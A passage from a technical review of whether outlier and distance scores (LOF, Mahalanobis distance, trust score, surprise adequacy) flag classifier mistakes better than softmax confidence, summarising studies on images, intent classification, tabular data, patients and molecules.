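The benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues shows this pattern. Its only distance-based score is the Mahalanobis distance, computed for an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better, and only values in the same row are comparable.

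| Test images | MSP | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary images* | | | |
| Wildlife cameras | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| Objects in 13 broad classes | 1.89 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Tissue slides | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| House numbers | 4.02 | 4.91 | 5.21 |
| *Changed images, same classes* | | | |
| CIFAR-100, with noise, blur and similar damage | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
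| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar kinds within known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| *Foreign images added* | | | |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as foreign | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers, with unknown digits as foreign | 147 | 146 | 124 |

The Mahalanobis distance was worse than MSP on the ordinary images of all six collections, with an AURC between 1.3 and 14 times as high. It was often, but not always, better when foreign images were added. On the wildlife camera images, with unknown animals as the foreign images, it had an AURC of 360, compared with 267 for MSP.

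To keep the focus on unknown classes, Jaeger and colleagues also removed the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images from the tests with foreign images, so a score wasn't penalized for failing to flag them. A developer who saw only the last two rows of the table might choose the Mahalanobis distance for a classifier whose inputs are nearly all ordinary, where MSP would work better.

In the benchmark, the vision transformer was more accurate than the smaller convolutional network on most collections, but its mistakes were not generally easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 94 to 99 per cent, but the AUROC of MSP for finding mistakes rose only from 0.94 to 0.95. On the house numbers, accuracy rose from 96 to 97 per cent, while the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.88.

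Jaeger and colleagues also tried to measure lack of knowledge separately from ambiguity. They ran each network 50 times with random parts switched off. Disagreement between the runs should indicate a lack of knowledge and work best on new classes. The average uncertainty within each run should indicate ambiguity and work best on ordinary images. Average uncertainty was generally the better measure on ordinary images, as expected, but disagreement had no similar advantage on changed or foreign ones. This gives reason to doubt that scores designed to detect a lack of knowledge do so in practice.

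The benchmark did not include LOF, so its results for the Mahalanobis distance are only indirect evidence about LOF. Szyc and colleagues showed that the two scores can rank images differently, so LOF might have done better or worse at finding mistakes. But neither score measures whether an input could belong to two classes, which is the most likely reason the Mahalanobis distance did poorly on ordinary images.

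### Medical images and the shape of feature space

In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine confidence scores on ordinary inputs only, because these make up most of what a medical classifier handles. They used six image collections: slides of colon tissue, kidney cells under a microscope, abdominal scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. None of the scores consistently beat softmax confidence. Tests with two other types of network gave the same result for the scores that didn't need separate training.

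Two of the scores were based on distance. One, Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), bases its confidence on how far an image is from the class centres in feature space. It needs a specially trained network, and on two collections the researchers couldn't make that network competitive. On breast ultrasound, for example, its accuracy was 56 per cent, against 74 per cent for the standard network. DUQ's results on those two collections are therefore a poor test of distance as a warning sign.

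The other was the trust score, which compares an input's distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest example of any other class. It did well on some collections but fell clearly behind on the kidney cells and chest X-rays. Bernhardt and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the training images in feature space and found that the classes were less well separated in these two collections. The network classified only 66 per cent of the kidney cells correctly.

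This agrees with the theory that distances work as a warning when the classes form separate clusters and fail when the clusters overlap. The evidence is limited because it comes from six collections and from looking at maps that distort distances. Still, a developer can make such a map before deciding whether to try a distance-based score.

Softmax confidence reached an AUROC above 0.75 on all six image collections, but on most of them, a threshold that flagged 20 per cent of the right answers still left a large share of the mistakes unflagged. A second score could help, although none of the nine did so reliably by itself.

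### Are surprising images more often misclassified?

Software testers have studied a question very similar to the one about LOF. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) expected a network to make more errors on inputs unlike its training data. They proposed two ways to measure an input's surprise, which they defined as the difference between its features and those of the training examples.

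Likelihood-based surprise is a density score. For a classifier, it uses only the training examples that the network puts in the same class as the new input. It places a small Gaussian bump on each of these examples in feature space and averages the bumps to estimate the density f(x) at the new input. The score is −log f(x). Unlike LOF, it doesn't compare this density with the density around the input's neighbours.

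Distance-based surprise is the ratio a/b, where a is the distance from the new input to the nearest training example with the same predicted class, and b is the distance from that example to the nearest one with a different predicted class. The ratio rises if the input is far from its own class or if the nearest example of that class is close to another class, so it partly measures how near the boundary between classes is.

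To test whether more surprising images are misclassified more often, Kim and colleagues sorted test images from least to most surprising and measured accuracy as they included more of them. The resulting curve plots one minus selective risk against coverage. Accuracy fell as more surprising images were added, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10. The digit network made only about 69 errors in 10,000 images, but the CIFAR-10 network made about 1,773, enough to show a clear trend.

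Low density in feature space was therefore a warning sign of mistakes on ordinary images. This is consistent with the example of the two overlapping Gaussian classes, where most errors fell in dense regions, because training tends to pull the classes apart in a network's later layers, so ambiguous images may end up in gaps that didn't exist in the original data. Using a separate density for each predicted class also helps because, as Kim and colleagues point out, an image can be surprising for one class even if it isn't surprising for the training data as a whole. A single LOF computed over all classes would miss such an image.

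The choice of layer can matter a great deal. Kim and colleagues also tested adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly to make the classifier get them wrong. For one kind of attack on the digit network, density-based surprise had an AUROC of 0.99 in the first layer they tested but only 0.38 in the last hidden layer, where the altered images tended to look more ordinary than the real ones. The distance ratio reached 0.99 in both layers.

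Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) found in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* that surprise can be highly sensitive to random choices in training, such as the network's starting values. Two networks with the same design and similar accuracy may therefore rank the same images differently. Anyone who computes LOF on a network's features should at least recheck the threshold after each retraining.

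Kim and colleagues didn't compare surprise with the network's own confidence as a predictor of ordinary mistakes. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, did so in a study of eight test sets and 32,200 trained models. The task was to choose which unlabelled inputs people should check first in order to find as many mistakes as possible. They repeated earlier experiments with DeepGini, a score computed from the softmax probabilities alone:

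1 − Σ pᵢ²

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more classes. For probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it is 0.49.

DeepGini found mistakes more effectively than the surprise measures and took less time to compute. MSP and the entropy of the probabilities performed as well as DeepGini. DeepGini was also better than the surprise measures at choosing new training examples, where a density score might have been expected to win because unfamiliar inputs should be especially valuable.

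Weiss and Tonella also note that distance-based surprise predicted faults better than likelihood-based surprise in earlier experiments. Information about the nearest boundary seems to predict mistakes better than density does. These comparisons evaluate each ranking on its own, so density could still help predict mistakes among images with the same softmax confidence.

### Mistakes that resemble foreign images

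There is also evidence that a classifier's mistakes and foreign images have something in common. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024) examines which ordinary images OOD detectors confuse with foreign ones, using a CIFAR-10 classifier, four detectors and four sets of foreign images.

When each detector's threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of the correctly classified images, it also accepted between 11 and 37 per cent of the foreign images, depending on the detector. When the threshold was set to accept 95 per cent of the misclassified images instead, it accepted between 39 and 85 per cent of the foreign ones. The share more than doubled for all four detectors, so they were much worse at telling foreign images from misclassified ones than from correctly classified ones.

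An OOD detector can therefore catch some mistakes as a side effect. These detections count as false alarms in an OOD test, but they are useful to an operator who wants to withhold unreliable answers. The joint evaluation in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* avoids this conflict.

In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues took a large set of foreign photographs of scenes and found the CIFAR-10 test image nearest to each in feature space. The classifier got 24 per cent of these neighbours wrong, about three times its error rate of 8 per cent on all test images. A rule that flagged all these neighbours as errors would still be wrong about three times out of four.

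The experiment didn't measure density, so it doesn't show that the mistakes lie in sparse regions, although LeVine and colleagues describe them that way. Every foreign image has a nearest ordinary image, whether that image lies in a crowded region or an empty one. On the researchers' two-dimensional map, both the foreign images and many of the mistakes lie in the middle, between the classes. That area could be a thinly populated gap or a place where several classes overlap, and LOF would be high only if it were a gap.

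The detectors could also confuse the two groups for a reason unrelated to density. Many use the class values, which can be low both for a foreign image that fits no class and for an ordinary image that fits several classes poorly. Such a detector would treat the two images alike even if the ordinary one had many close neighbours in the training data.

LeVine and colleagues' own detector, AbeT, depends on this resemblance. During training, the network learns to assign each image a temperature, a number that divides the class values before softmax. A higher temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly, so the network can reduce the penalty for wrong answers by raising the temperature on images it tends to get wrong. The detector finds foreign images partly because the network responds to them as it does to images it gets wrong.

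This stopped working when the network made too few mistakes to learn from. The researchers trained it on handwritten digits and used pictures of textures as foreign images. Between the third and eighth passes through the training data, the network's accuracy on the training digits rose from 88 to 98 per cent, while the detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.08. After the eighth pass, the detector usually rated textures as more ordinary than digits.

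## Text, tables and molecules

On text, researchers have used LOF to find out-of-scope requests rather than classification mistakes. On tables and molecules, they have tested whether related outlier scores predict a classifier's mistakes, and the classifier's own confidence usually predicted them better.

### Requests outside a chatbot's list

A bank's chatbot first has to work out what a customer wants, such as replacing a card or changing an address. Developers call this the intent, and they train a classifier on example requests for a fixed list of intents. If a customer asks about something that isn't on the list, such as a mortgage, the intent is unknown. The request is a foreign input, and any answer the classifier gives will be wrong because it can only choose from the list.

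Lin and Xu (2019), in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*, computed LOF from distances in the intent classifier's feature space and treated requests with a high LOF as having an unknown intent. They trained the classifier with a large margin cosine loss, which scores each intent by the cosine of the angle between the request's features and a vector representing that intent. During training, the loss subtracts a margin from the cosine of the correct intent.

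Suppose a request has a cosine of 0.8 with the correct intent and 0.6 with the closest rival. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, the correct intent gets a probability of 0.88, so ordinary training has little left to improve. A margin of 0.3 lowers the correct intent's cosine to 0.5 in the loss, and its probability drops to 0.27. Training therefore keeps pulling the request towards its own intent and away from the rival. This should produce tight groups with wide gaps between them, which suits LOF. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019), which uses the method as a comparison, reports that Lin and Xu got better results with this loss than with ordinary training.

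*A Post-processing Method for Detecting Unknown Intent of Dialogue System* (2020) applies LOF to an already trained classifier, so no special training is needed. It uses the features from the layer just before the class values, on the grounds that they contain more of a request's meaning than the class values.

Later work used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and other distances. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, the Mahalanobis distance and a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a request's wording is under two language models. The Mahalanobis distance was best at detecting out-of-domain requests. It also performed far better than the straight-line distance, because the latter ignores correlations between features.

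Correlations between features can greatly change the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 20. The second is much larger because ordinary requests almost never combine a high value of one feature with a low value of the other.

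LOF with the straight-line distance has the same weakness unless the reference set is dense enough to reveal the pattern. A developer could rescale the features to remove the correlations before computing LOF, but this requires estimating the covariance matrix, which caused problems for the Mahalanobis distance in the simulation with 1,000 dimensions. But on requests, Podolskiy and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance needed less training data than the other scores.

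### Mistakes on known intents

None of these results shows whether LOF flags a classifier's mistakes. A test for unknown intents counts a request as ordinary if its intent is on the list, even if the classifier assigns it the wrong intent. Suppose a bank's list includes "track a new card" and "report a lost card". The request "Where is my card?" could belong to either, and it resembles many training requests for both. A network trained with a margin might place it in the gap between the two groups, where LOF would be high, or well inside the wrong group, where LOF would be low.

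Some researchers look for a transformer's uncertain answers without measuring distances between inputs. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices* (2023), for example, uses the model's attention matrices, which record how strongly each word affects how the model processes the others.

The intent studies date from 2019 to 2021, and their findings may not carry over to classifiers built on large language models, where hubs could make LOF less local. A developer with labelled requests can test LOF by ranking only those with known intents and checking whether the misclassified ones score higher than the correctly classified ones.

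### Which rows of a table do most classifiers get wrong?

Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier (2014), in *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity*, looked for the causes of mistakes in more than 190,000 examples from 64 datasets, most of them ordinary tables. They used nine kinds of classifier, including decision trees, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They split each dataset into ten parts and classified each part after training on the other nine, then repeated this five times in all with different splits. Unlike the forest in the time-series experiment, no classifier had trained on the rows it was classifying.

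A row's hardness is the share of these attempts that misclassified it. At least half of the classifiers misclassified 17.5 per cent of the rows, and all nine misclassified 2.3 per cent. The classifiers got only 38.3 per cent of the rows right every time.

To explain the differences, Smith and colleagues computed several properties of each row. The share of a row's nearest neighbours that have a different label was the most closely related to hardness, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that both put the rows in the same order. The depth at which a decision tree classified the row had a correlation of only 0.32 to 0.48, depending on the tree.

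The correlation was 0.67 with the neural network's mistakes and 0.65 with those of the nearest-neighbour classifier, so it did not arise only because a nearest-neighbour classifier errs when the neighbours disagree with the row's label. Smith and colleagues concluded that class overlap is a principal cause of mistakes.

An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Study of Instance Hardness*, sorted the rows by degree of overlap. On the 57 datasets from a public archive, the classifiers misclassified 83 per cent of the high-overlap rows, 35 per cent of the low-overlap rows and 3.4 per cent of the rest. On seven datasets from other sources, the figures were 79, 44 and 16 per cent, so overlap explained less there.

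The importance of overlap also varied between datasets in the later version, which used a measure of hardness based on the classifiers' scores. The correlation between hardness and disagreeing neighbours was 0.90 for census records used to predict income, but 0.35 for radar signals and 0.09 for mushrooms, where the classifiers made hardly any mistakes.

Rows in small classes were also harder to classify, mainly because overlap with other classes caused more errors for them. For example, two positions in a chess dataset each had a different label from 64 per cent of their neighbours. The one in the largest class was misclassified in 24 per cent of attempts, compared with 49 per cent for the one in a smaller class.

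An operator can't use the share of disagreeing neighbours as a warning sign, because it depends on the row's correct label, which is missing for a new input. The share also doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are, so a row with a high share could lie in a crowded region or a sparse one. The finding makes LOF less promising as an error flag, but many of the overlapping rows may still have been in sparse regions.

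### Outliers that are easy and ordinary rows that are hard

Smith and colleagues plotted an invented dataset to show how an outlier can differ from a hard example. Two of its points lie far from all the others, but nearly every classifier would get them right. Another point would nearly always be misclassified, but an outlier detector that ignores labels would not flag it.

They also looked at the Local Outlier Probability (LoOP), a variant of LOF that compares densities but gives the result as a probability between 0 and 1. LOF has no upper limit, and a value of 1.1 may indicate an outlier in one dataset while 2 is ordinary in another. LoOP makes values comparable across datasets, on the assumption that an input's neighbours are centred on it and that their distances from it follow half of a bell-shaped curve.

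According to Smith and colleagues, LoOP often misses hard rows and flags easy ones. Of the 13 examples they list, five were wrong in every attempt. These had LoOP scores of 0, 0.04, 0.22, 0.26 and 1, so LoOP clearly flagged only one. Four others were wrong in at most 7 per cent of attempts but had scores between 0.96 and 1.

This is the most direct evidence from tabular data on a close relative of LOF, but it is weak. The researchers chose the four easy rows because their LoOP was high, so we can't tell from them how often easy rows have high LoOP. They reported how their other measures correlate with hardness, but not how LoOP does. A score can fail on several chosen rows and still have an AUROC above 0.5 across a whole dataset.

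### A density test and a local accuracy test for patients

If most mistakes come from class overlap, an outlier score should be paired with a test that detects it. *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Rios and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a pair for clinical use. Under its density principle, a new patient must be close to the training data. Under its local fit principle, the classifier must have been accurate on the training patients most similar to the new one. A prediction should pass both tests before a doctor relies on it.

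The two tests detect different problems. Suppose a hospital trained its classifier on adults and a child arrives. The child should fail the density test, however accurate the classifier was on the most similar adults. A 60-year-old with common symptoms should pass the density test, but should fail the local test if the classifier was wrong about four of the ten most similar patients.

The local test can be misleading if it uses patients the classifier was trained on. In the worked LOF example, the input at 0.15 lay exactly on the border between two classes. A classifier with its boundary there gets all four nearby training points right, so the input passes both tests even though either class is equally likely. A flexible classifier can fit nearly all its training data in this way. Using labelled patients that the classifier has not trained on avoids the problem, but requires setting some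 patients aside.

Nicora and colleagues also describe an older test that combines both ideas. It adds the new patient to the training data, retrains the classifier and checks how much the predicted probability changes. A large change means the patient added information the classifier lacked, so the first prediction was unreliable. Retraining for every patient takes a lot of computation, and a hospital may no longer have access to the original training data.

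Nicora and colleagues applied their two principles to simulated data and to predictions of death in intensive care. In *RelAI*, Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2025) later presented software for judging single predictions and tested it on synthetic data and on data from patients with multiple sclerosis. On the synthetic data, it identified unreliable predictions better than the alternatives. Among the patients, the predictions it marked as reliable were more accurate than the others. These results don't show how much the density score contributed, because the software combines it with a local accuracy test that may have caught most of the mistakes.

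Reliable predictions were also associated with patients' sex, place of residence and eye symptoms. A hospital that withheld the other predictions would therefore provide predictions for some groups of patients less often than for others.

### Forest distances for penguins and proteins

The proximity forest from the time-series experiment can work with any data for which a distance exists. Shaw and colleagues extended it to tables and graphs. In one demonstration, they trained a forest on penguin measurements and drew a two-dimensional map of the training examples based on forest proximity. They coloured the penguins with the highest outlier scores in each class red, and these points often looked isolated on the map.

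The demonstration doesn't measure whether outlier scores are linked to errors. It doesn't show which penguins the forest misclassified, and it uses training examples. Even the agreement between the map and the outlier scores is weak evidence, because both come from the same proximities.

The experiment with graphs would have been a better test of whether outlier scores flag mistakes, but Shaw and colleagues report only its accuracy. Each graph represented a protein as parts connected by lines, and the task was to tell enzymes from other proteins. The forest classified 77.7 per cent of about 112 test proteins correctly, which leaves 25 mistakes. A nearest-neighbour classifier using the same distance classified 62.5 per cent correctly. The AUROC of an uninformative outlier score would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.07, so even this small test set could have revealed a strong effect.

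On 31 small tables, a random forest usually classified best, ahead of a proximity forest with 100 trees. A random forest also supplies the same kind of proximities, so a developer who wants to compute LOF from forest proximity on a table can start with one.

### Molecules: distance against class probability

Chemists train classifiers to predict whether a molecule is toxic or acts on a particular protein, so they can decide which molecules to make and test. A model's applicability domain is the range of molecules for which its predictions are reliable, and international principles for validating such models require one. Many researchers have defined the domain by distance to the training molecules, which makes the field a good source of evidence on whether distance predicts mistakes.

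*Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, 2017) compared the two main approaches on ten datasets with six types of classifier. Each molecule was described by a list of features, such as how often certain fragments occur in it. The novelty measures used only these features and the five nearest training molecules. One was the k-nearest-neighbour distance, and another was the average cosine similarity to the neighbours. A third averaged the vectors from the molecule to its neighbours, which cancel out if the neighbours surround it and add up if they all lie on one side. None compared a molecule's density with that of its neighbours, as LOF does.

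The confidence measures used the classifier's output, mainly its class probabilities. Every confidence measure had a better average rank over the ten datasets than every novelty measure, for each of the six classifiers.

The published scores need converting before they can be compared with others. Klingspohn and colleagues measured how well each score ranks positive molecules above negative ones, so a random ranking of the mistakes gets far more than 0.5. Let Sens be the share of positive molecules that the classifier gets right and Spec the share of negative ones. Their area under the curve is then

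AUC = Sens · Spec + [Sens · (1 − Spec) + (1 − Sens) · Spec] · A

where A is the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones among molecules with the same predicted class. The paper gives the value of AUC for A = 0.5 and A = 1 but doesn't solve for A. It does give Sens and Spec for random forests on two datasets, which allows the following calculation. The Ames data concern whether a substance causes mutations in bacteria, and the FXa data whether it acts on a protein involved in blood clotting.

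| Score | Ames: published AUC | Ames: AUROC for mistakes | FXa: published AUC | FXa: AUROC for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity to 5 neighbours | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Distance to 5th neighbour | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

Rounding in the published figures could shift the converted values by about 0.02 for Ames and 0.06 for FXa. On Ames, where the forest got roughly a fifth of the molecules wrong, distance was no better than guessing at flagging its errors. On FXa, where the forest got fewer than 5 per cent wrong, distance was useful, though probably less so than class probability. The overlapping and separated Gaussian classes showed the same pattern, as low density flagged mistakes only where there were few of them.

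The random forest's class probability ranked mistakes significantly better than chance on all ten datasets, and cosine similarity did so on five. Four of those five were the only datasets with more than 6,000 molecules, where a statistical test can detect even a slight advantage, such as the 0.54 on Ames.

Novelty predicted mistakes best for the nearest-neighbour classifier. The average distance to the five nearest neighbours beat chance on eight datasets with that classifier and on four with random forests. This fits the theory that nearest-neighbour classifiers are vulnerable in sparse regions. The nearest-neighbour classifier's class probability still ranked its mistakes better than novelty did.

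Klingspohn and colleagues explain the weak results in line with the theory, saying that an isolated molecule may lie in a tail that points away from the boundary, where it is easy to classify. They add that distances in so many dimensions may be unreliable.

Confidence is also less useful when the classifier is poor, because its class probabilities are poor too. On a liver toxicity dataset where the forest did only slightly better than guessing, no score could separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

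### Local thresholds and molecules chosen for high confidence

One method from chemistry is more similar to LOF. *A novel applicability domain technique for mapping predictive reliability* builds on an approach that gives every training molecule its own distance threshold. The approach first computes each training molecule's average distance to its k nearest neighbours. It then sets a cut-off for the whole dataset at the third quartile of these averages plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. Each molecule's threshold is its average distance to all training molecules within that cut-off.

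For the eight reference points in the worked LOF example, with k = 2, the cut-off is about 5.4. The new input at 0.8 is 0.5 away from its nearest reference point, 0.3, which has a threshold of 0.2, so the input falls outside. The input at 18 is 2 away from its nearest reference point, 16, which has a threshold of 3, so it falls inside. LOF also ranks the input at 0.8 as more suspect, while plain distance ranks the input at 18 as more suspect.

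Distance can have an advantage over confidence when the inputs have already been selected for high confidence. *PROFIS*, a program for designing new molecules, searches for those that a classifier confidently predicts to be active against a chosen target. Nearly all the molecules it proposes will therefore have high confidence, including any that the classifier wrongly predicts to be active. For this reason, its developers define the applicability domain by similarity to the three nearest training molecules. The molecules in Klingspohn and colleagues' ten datasets were not selected for high confidence, so their results don't count against using distance here.

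### New chemical scaffolds

Klingspohn and colleagues divided most of their datasets at random, which can put molecules closely related to a test molecule in the training data. A stricter test splits the data by scaffold, the core of rings and links to which a molecule's other atoms attach, so that no scaffold appears in both the training and test data. The test molecules are then less like the training molecules, so distance should matter more.

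In *Reliability-aware molecular screening for drug-induced liver injury in predictive toxicology*, Jin, Sun and colleagues (2026) used such splits on 475 molecules, about half of which cause liver injury. They defined a molecule's novelty as one minus its highest Tanimoto similarity to any training molecule. Tanimoto similarity is the number of fragments two molecules share, divided by the number found in either. If one molecule has 40 fragments, the other has 50, and they share 30, there are 60 distinct fragments in total, so the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

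They used novelty to adjust a form of conformal prediction. The system keeps a class in its answer set if one minus the class's probability is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a molecule with an 80 per cent probability of being harmful gets only the class "harmful", because one minus the probability of "harmless" is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.85, it gets both classes, which amounts to withholding the answer.

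Jin and colleagues used labelled molecules outside the training data to set three thresholds: one for all molecules, one for the less novel half and one for the more novel half. Each new molecule got the higher of the overall threshold and the one for its half. Over 20 splits, adding the novelty thresholds raised the share of prediction sets that contained the correct class from 93.7 to 94.9 per cent, and the average number of classes per set from 1.521 to 1.604.

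The fall in single answers accounts for nearly all of the fall in errors. If no set was empty, the share of molecules with a single answer fell from 47.9 to 39.6 per cent. A set with both classes can't be wrong, so all the mistakes are among the single answers. Their error rate was 13.2 per cent (6.3/47.9) with one threshold and 12.9 per cent (5.1/39.6) with the novelty thresholds. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have left it at 13.2 per cent. Jin and colleagues also attribute the gain mainly to greater caution.

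However, this is a poor test of ranking molecules by novelty, because the system always takes the higher threshold and so can become more cautious about familiar molecules too. The system also set its thresholds using only 47 labelled molecules on average, or about 24 in each half, so one or two unusual molecules could determine a threshold.

The classifier's AUROC for telling harmful molecules from harmless ones fell from 0.86 to 0.60 on each of two collections from other sources. The researchers had first removed from these collections every molecule that shared a scaffold with the original data. Unfamiliar chemistry may be part of the reason for the drop, but the labels also came from different sources, and distance can't detect a change in how people assign labels.

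*Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* describes a check that would separate the effects better. The check sorts test molecules into bins by distance to the training data and measures performance in each bin. If the classifier does badly in a distant bin, chemists can make and test more molecules of that kind.

### Results by type of data

The table sets out what each study compared. A dash marks a gap that none of these studies fills.

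| Data | Target | Score | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests (Lin and Xu) | Foreign inputs | LOF after margin training | LOF after ordinary training | Margin training better |
| Requests (Podolskiy and colleagues) | Foreign inputs | Mahalanobis distance | MSP, likelihood ratio, straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance best |
| Requests | Mistakes | LOF | MSP | — |
| Tables (Smith and colleagues) | Mistakes | LoOP, a variant of LOF | None | Missed hard rows and flagged easy ones, in chosen examples |
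| Tables | Mistakes | LOF | MSP | — |
| Patients (Peracchio and colleagues) | Mistakes | Combined reliability verdict | Predictions marked unreliable | Reliable predictions more accurate |
| Penguins (Shaw and colleagues) | None | Forest outlier score | None | Visual match with a map |
| Protein graphs | Mistakes | LOF | Forest vote share | — |
| Molecules, mostly random splits (Klingspohn and colleagues) | Mistakes | Distance to 5th neighbour | Class probability | AUROC 0.48 against 0.73 on Ames, 0.68 against 0.80 on FXa |
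| Molecules, new scaffolds (Jin and colleagues) | Mistakes | Thresholds adjusted for novelty | One threshold | Error rate of single answers 12.9% against 13.2% |
| Molecules, older ones for training and newer ones for testing | Mistakes | LOF | Class probability | — |

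## Neighbour scores that use the predicted label

LOF ignores the predicted class, so an input gets the same score whether the prediction is sensible or absurd. The share of neighbours whose label differs from the input's correct label tracked mistakes closely on tabular data. After deployment, the predicted label can replace the correct one in this calculation. If a classifier predicts "ill" for a patient and nine of the ten nearest training examples are healthy, the neighbours don't support the prediction, however close they are.

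### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into the trust score in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. It works with any classifier because it uses only the predicted class, labelled training examples and a distance measure. The calculation has three steps.

1. Within each class, measure the distance from every training example to its k-th nearest neighbour of the same class. Drop the share α of examples with the largest distances, since these may be outliers.

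2. Find the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class, and to the nearest remaining example of any other class.

3. Divide the second distance by the first:

   trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

A value below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one. Jiang and colleagues used k = 10 throughout and chose α by cross-validation. They found that neither choice mattered much.

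In one example, 14 training points lie at the whole numbers from 0 to 13. Class A has the points from 0 to 5 and a stray at 7. Class B has the points from 8 to 13 and a stray at 6. With α = 1/7, the first step drops one point from each class, the stray in both cases. LOF uses all 14 points and k = 2.

| Input | Predicted class | LOF | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | A | 1.00 | 4.5/0.5 = 9.0 |
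| 6.9 | A | 1.00 | 1.1/1.9 = 0.58 |
| 6.9 | B | 1.00 | 1.9/1.1 = 1.73 |
| −3 | A | 2.33 | 11/3 = 3.67 |

The input at 6.9 lies where the classes overlap, and the data there are as dense as anywhere else, so its LOF is 1. A flexible classifier that has fitted the stray example at 7 may predict A, and the trust score of 0.58 flags that prediction. Without the filter, the stray would be the nearest example of class A, 0.1 away, and the trust score would be 0.9/0.1, or 9. The input at −3 lies well outside the data, as its LOF indicates, but its trust score is too high to flag it because class B is much further away than class A.

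The filter can also remove useful examples. If the example at 7 belonged to a rare but genuine type of class A, dropping it would make a correct answer at 6.9 look wrong.

A trust score below 1 means that the classifier disagrees with a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the filtered examples. The score should therefore be most useful when the nearest-neighbour classifier does well on the inputs that the main classifier gets wrong. If the nearest-neighbour classifier is more accurate overall, the developer may do better to use its predictions instead of the main classifier's.

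### Agreeing with the best classifier can still be wrong

Jiang and colleagues assume that each class has a dense region, and that an input clearly closer to one class's region than to another's is more likely to belong to the closer class. Under these assumptions, they proved that with enough training data, a trust score well below 1 means that the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier, and a score well above 1 means that it agrees. How far from 1 the score must be depends on a margin in the assumptions.

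A prediction that agrees with the best possible classifier can still be wrong, because that classifier also makes mistakes on ambiguous inputs. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers unreasonable decisions, not misclassification in general.

The guarantee also does not help where the dense regions overlap. For the two Gaussian classes with means −1 and 1, after the sparsest 5 per cent of each class is dropped, one class still extends up to 0.96 and the other down to −0.96. Between these points, more data brings the nearest example of each class closer to the input, and the ratio comes to depend on which class happens to have an example right beside it. Distances to several neighbours, which the formula allows, would be steadier. The published code has another filter, which drops training examples whose neighbours mostly have other labels, but Jiang and colleagues did not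 test it.

### Where the trust score beat confidence

In the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues used five small public datasets and three types of classifier: neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. They ranked test examples by each score and measured how many of the most suspect examples were misclassified. The trust score found errors more precisely than the classifier's own confidence across the datasets and classifiers.

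It also beat a ratio of the distances to the two closest classes, which ignores the predicted label. That ratio measures whether an input lies between classes, but not whether the classifier chose the nearer one. This comparison is the most direct evidence that using the predicted label helps, although the density filter may account for part of the difference.

Jiang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits for progressively longer. The trust score stayed ahead of the network's confidence, but its lead shrank as the network improved.

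The score had little or no advantage on larger image collections. The networks were 99.07 per cent accurate on digits, 95.45 per cent on house numbers and 93.56 per cent on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues measured distances in the networks' last layers, and changing the layer made little difference. In some tests they first compressed the features to 20 dimensions. They describe the result on CIFAR-100, where the accuracy was 70.48 per cent, as essentially negative.

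High accuracy can't explain that last result, but the number of classes may partly explain it. With a hundred classes, the numerator of the ratio is the smallest of 99 distances, so some other class is likely to have an example nearby by chance. Each class also has only 500 training images. The theory suggests that having many features need not be a problem if the data vary in only a few independent ways, but it applies when there is enough data, and 500 images per class may be too few.

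### Breiman's outlier measure and the missing true class

Random forests have an older score that compares an example with its own class. Breiman's outlier measure uses forest proximities, and R Documentation's *outlier* page gives the calculation in a widely used package. For each example, it divides the number of examples n by the sum of squared proximities to the members of the same class:

raw measure = n / Σ proximity²

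It then subtracts the median of the raw measures in that class and divides by their typical deviation from the median. An example unlike the rest of its class gets a high value. MathWorks' *outlierMeasure* function does a similar calculation and optionally takes the true labels as input. It ignores the sign of the difference from the median, so an unusually typical example can also get a raised value.

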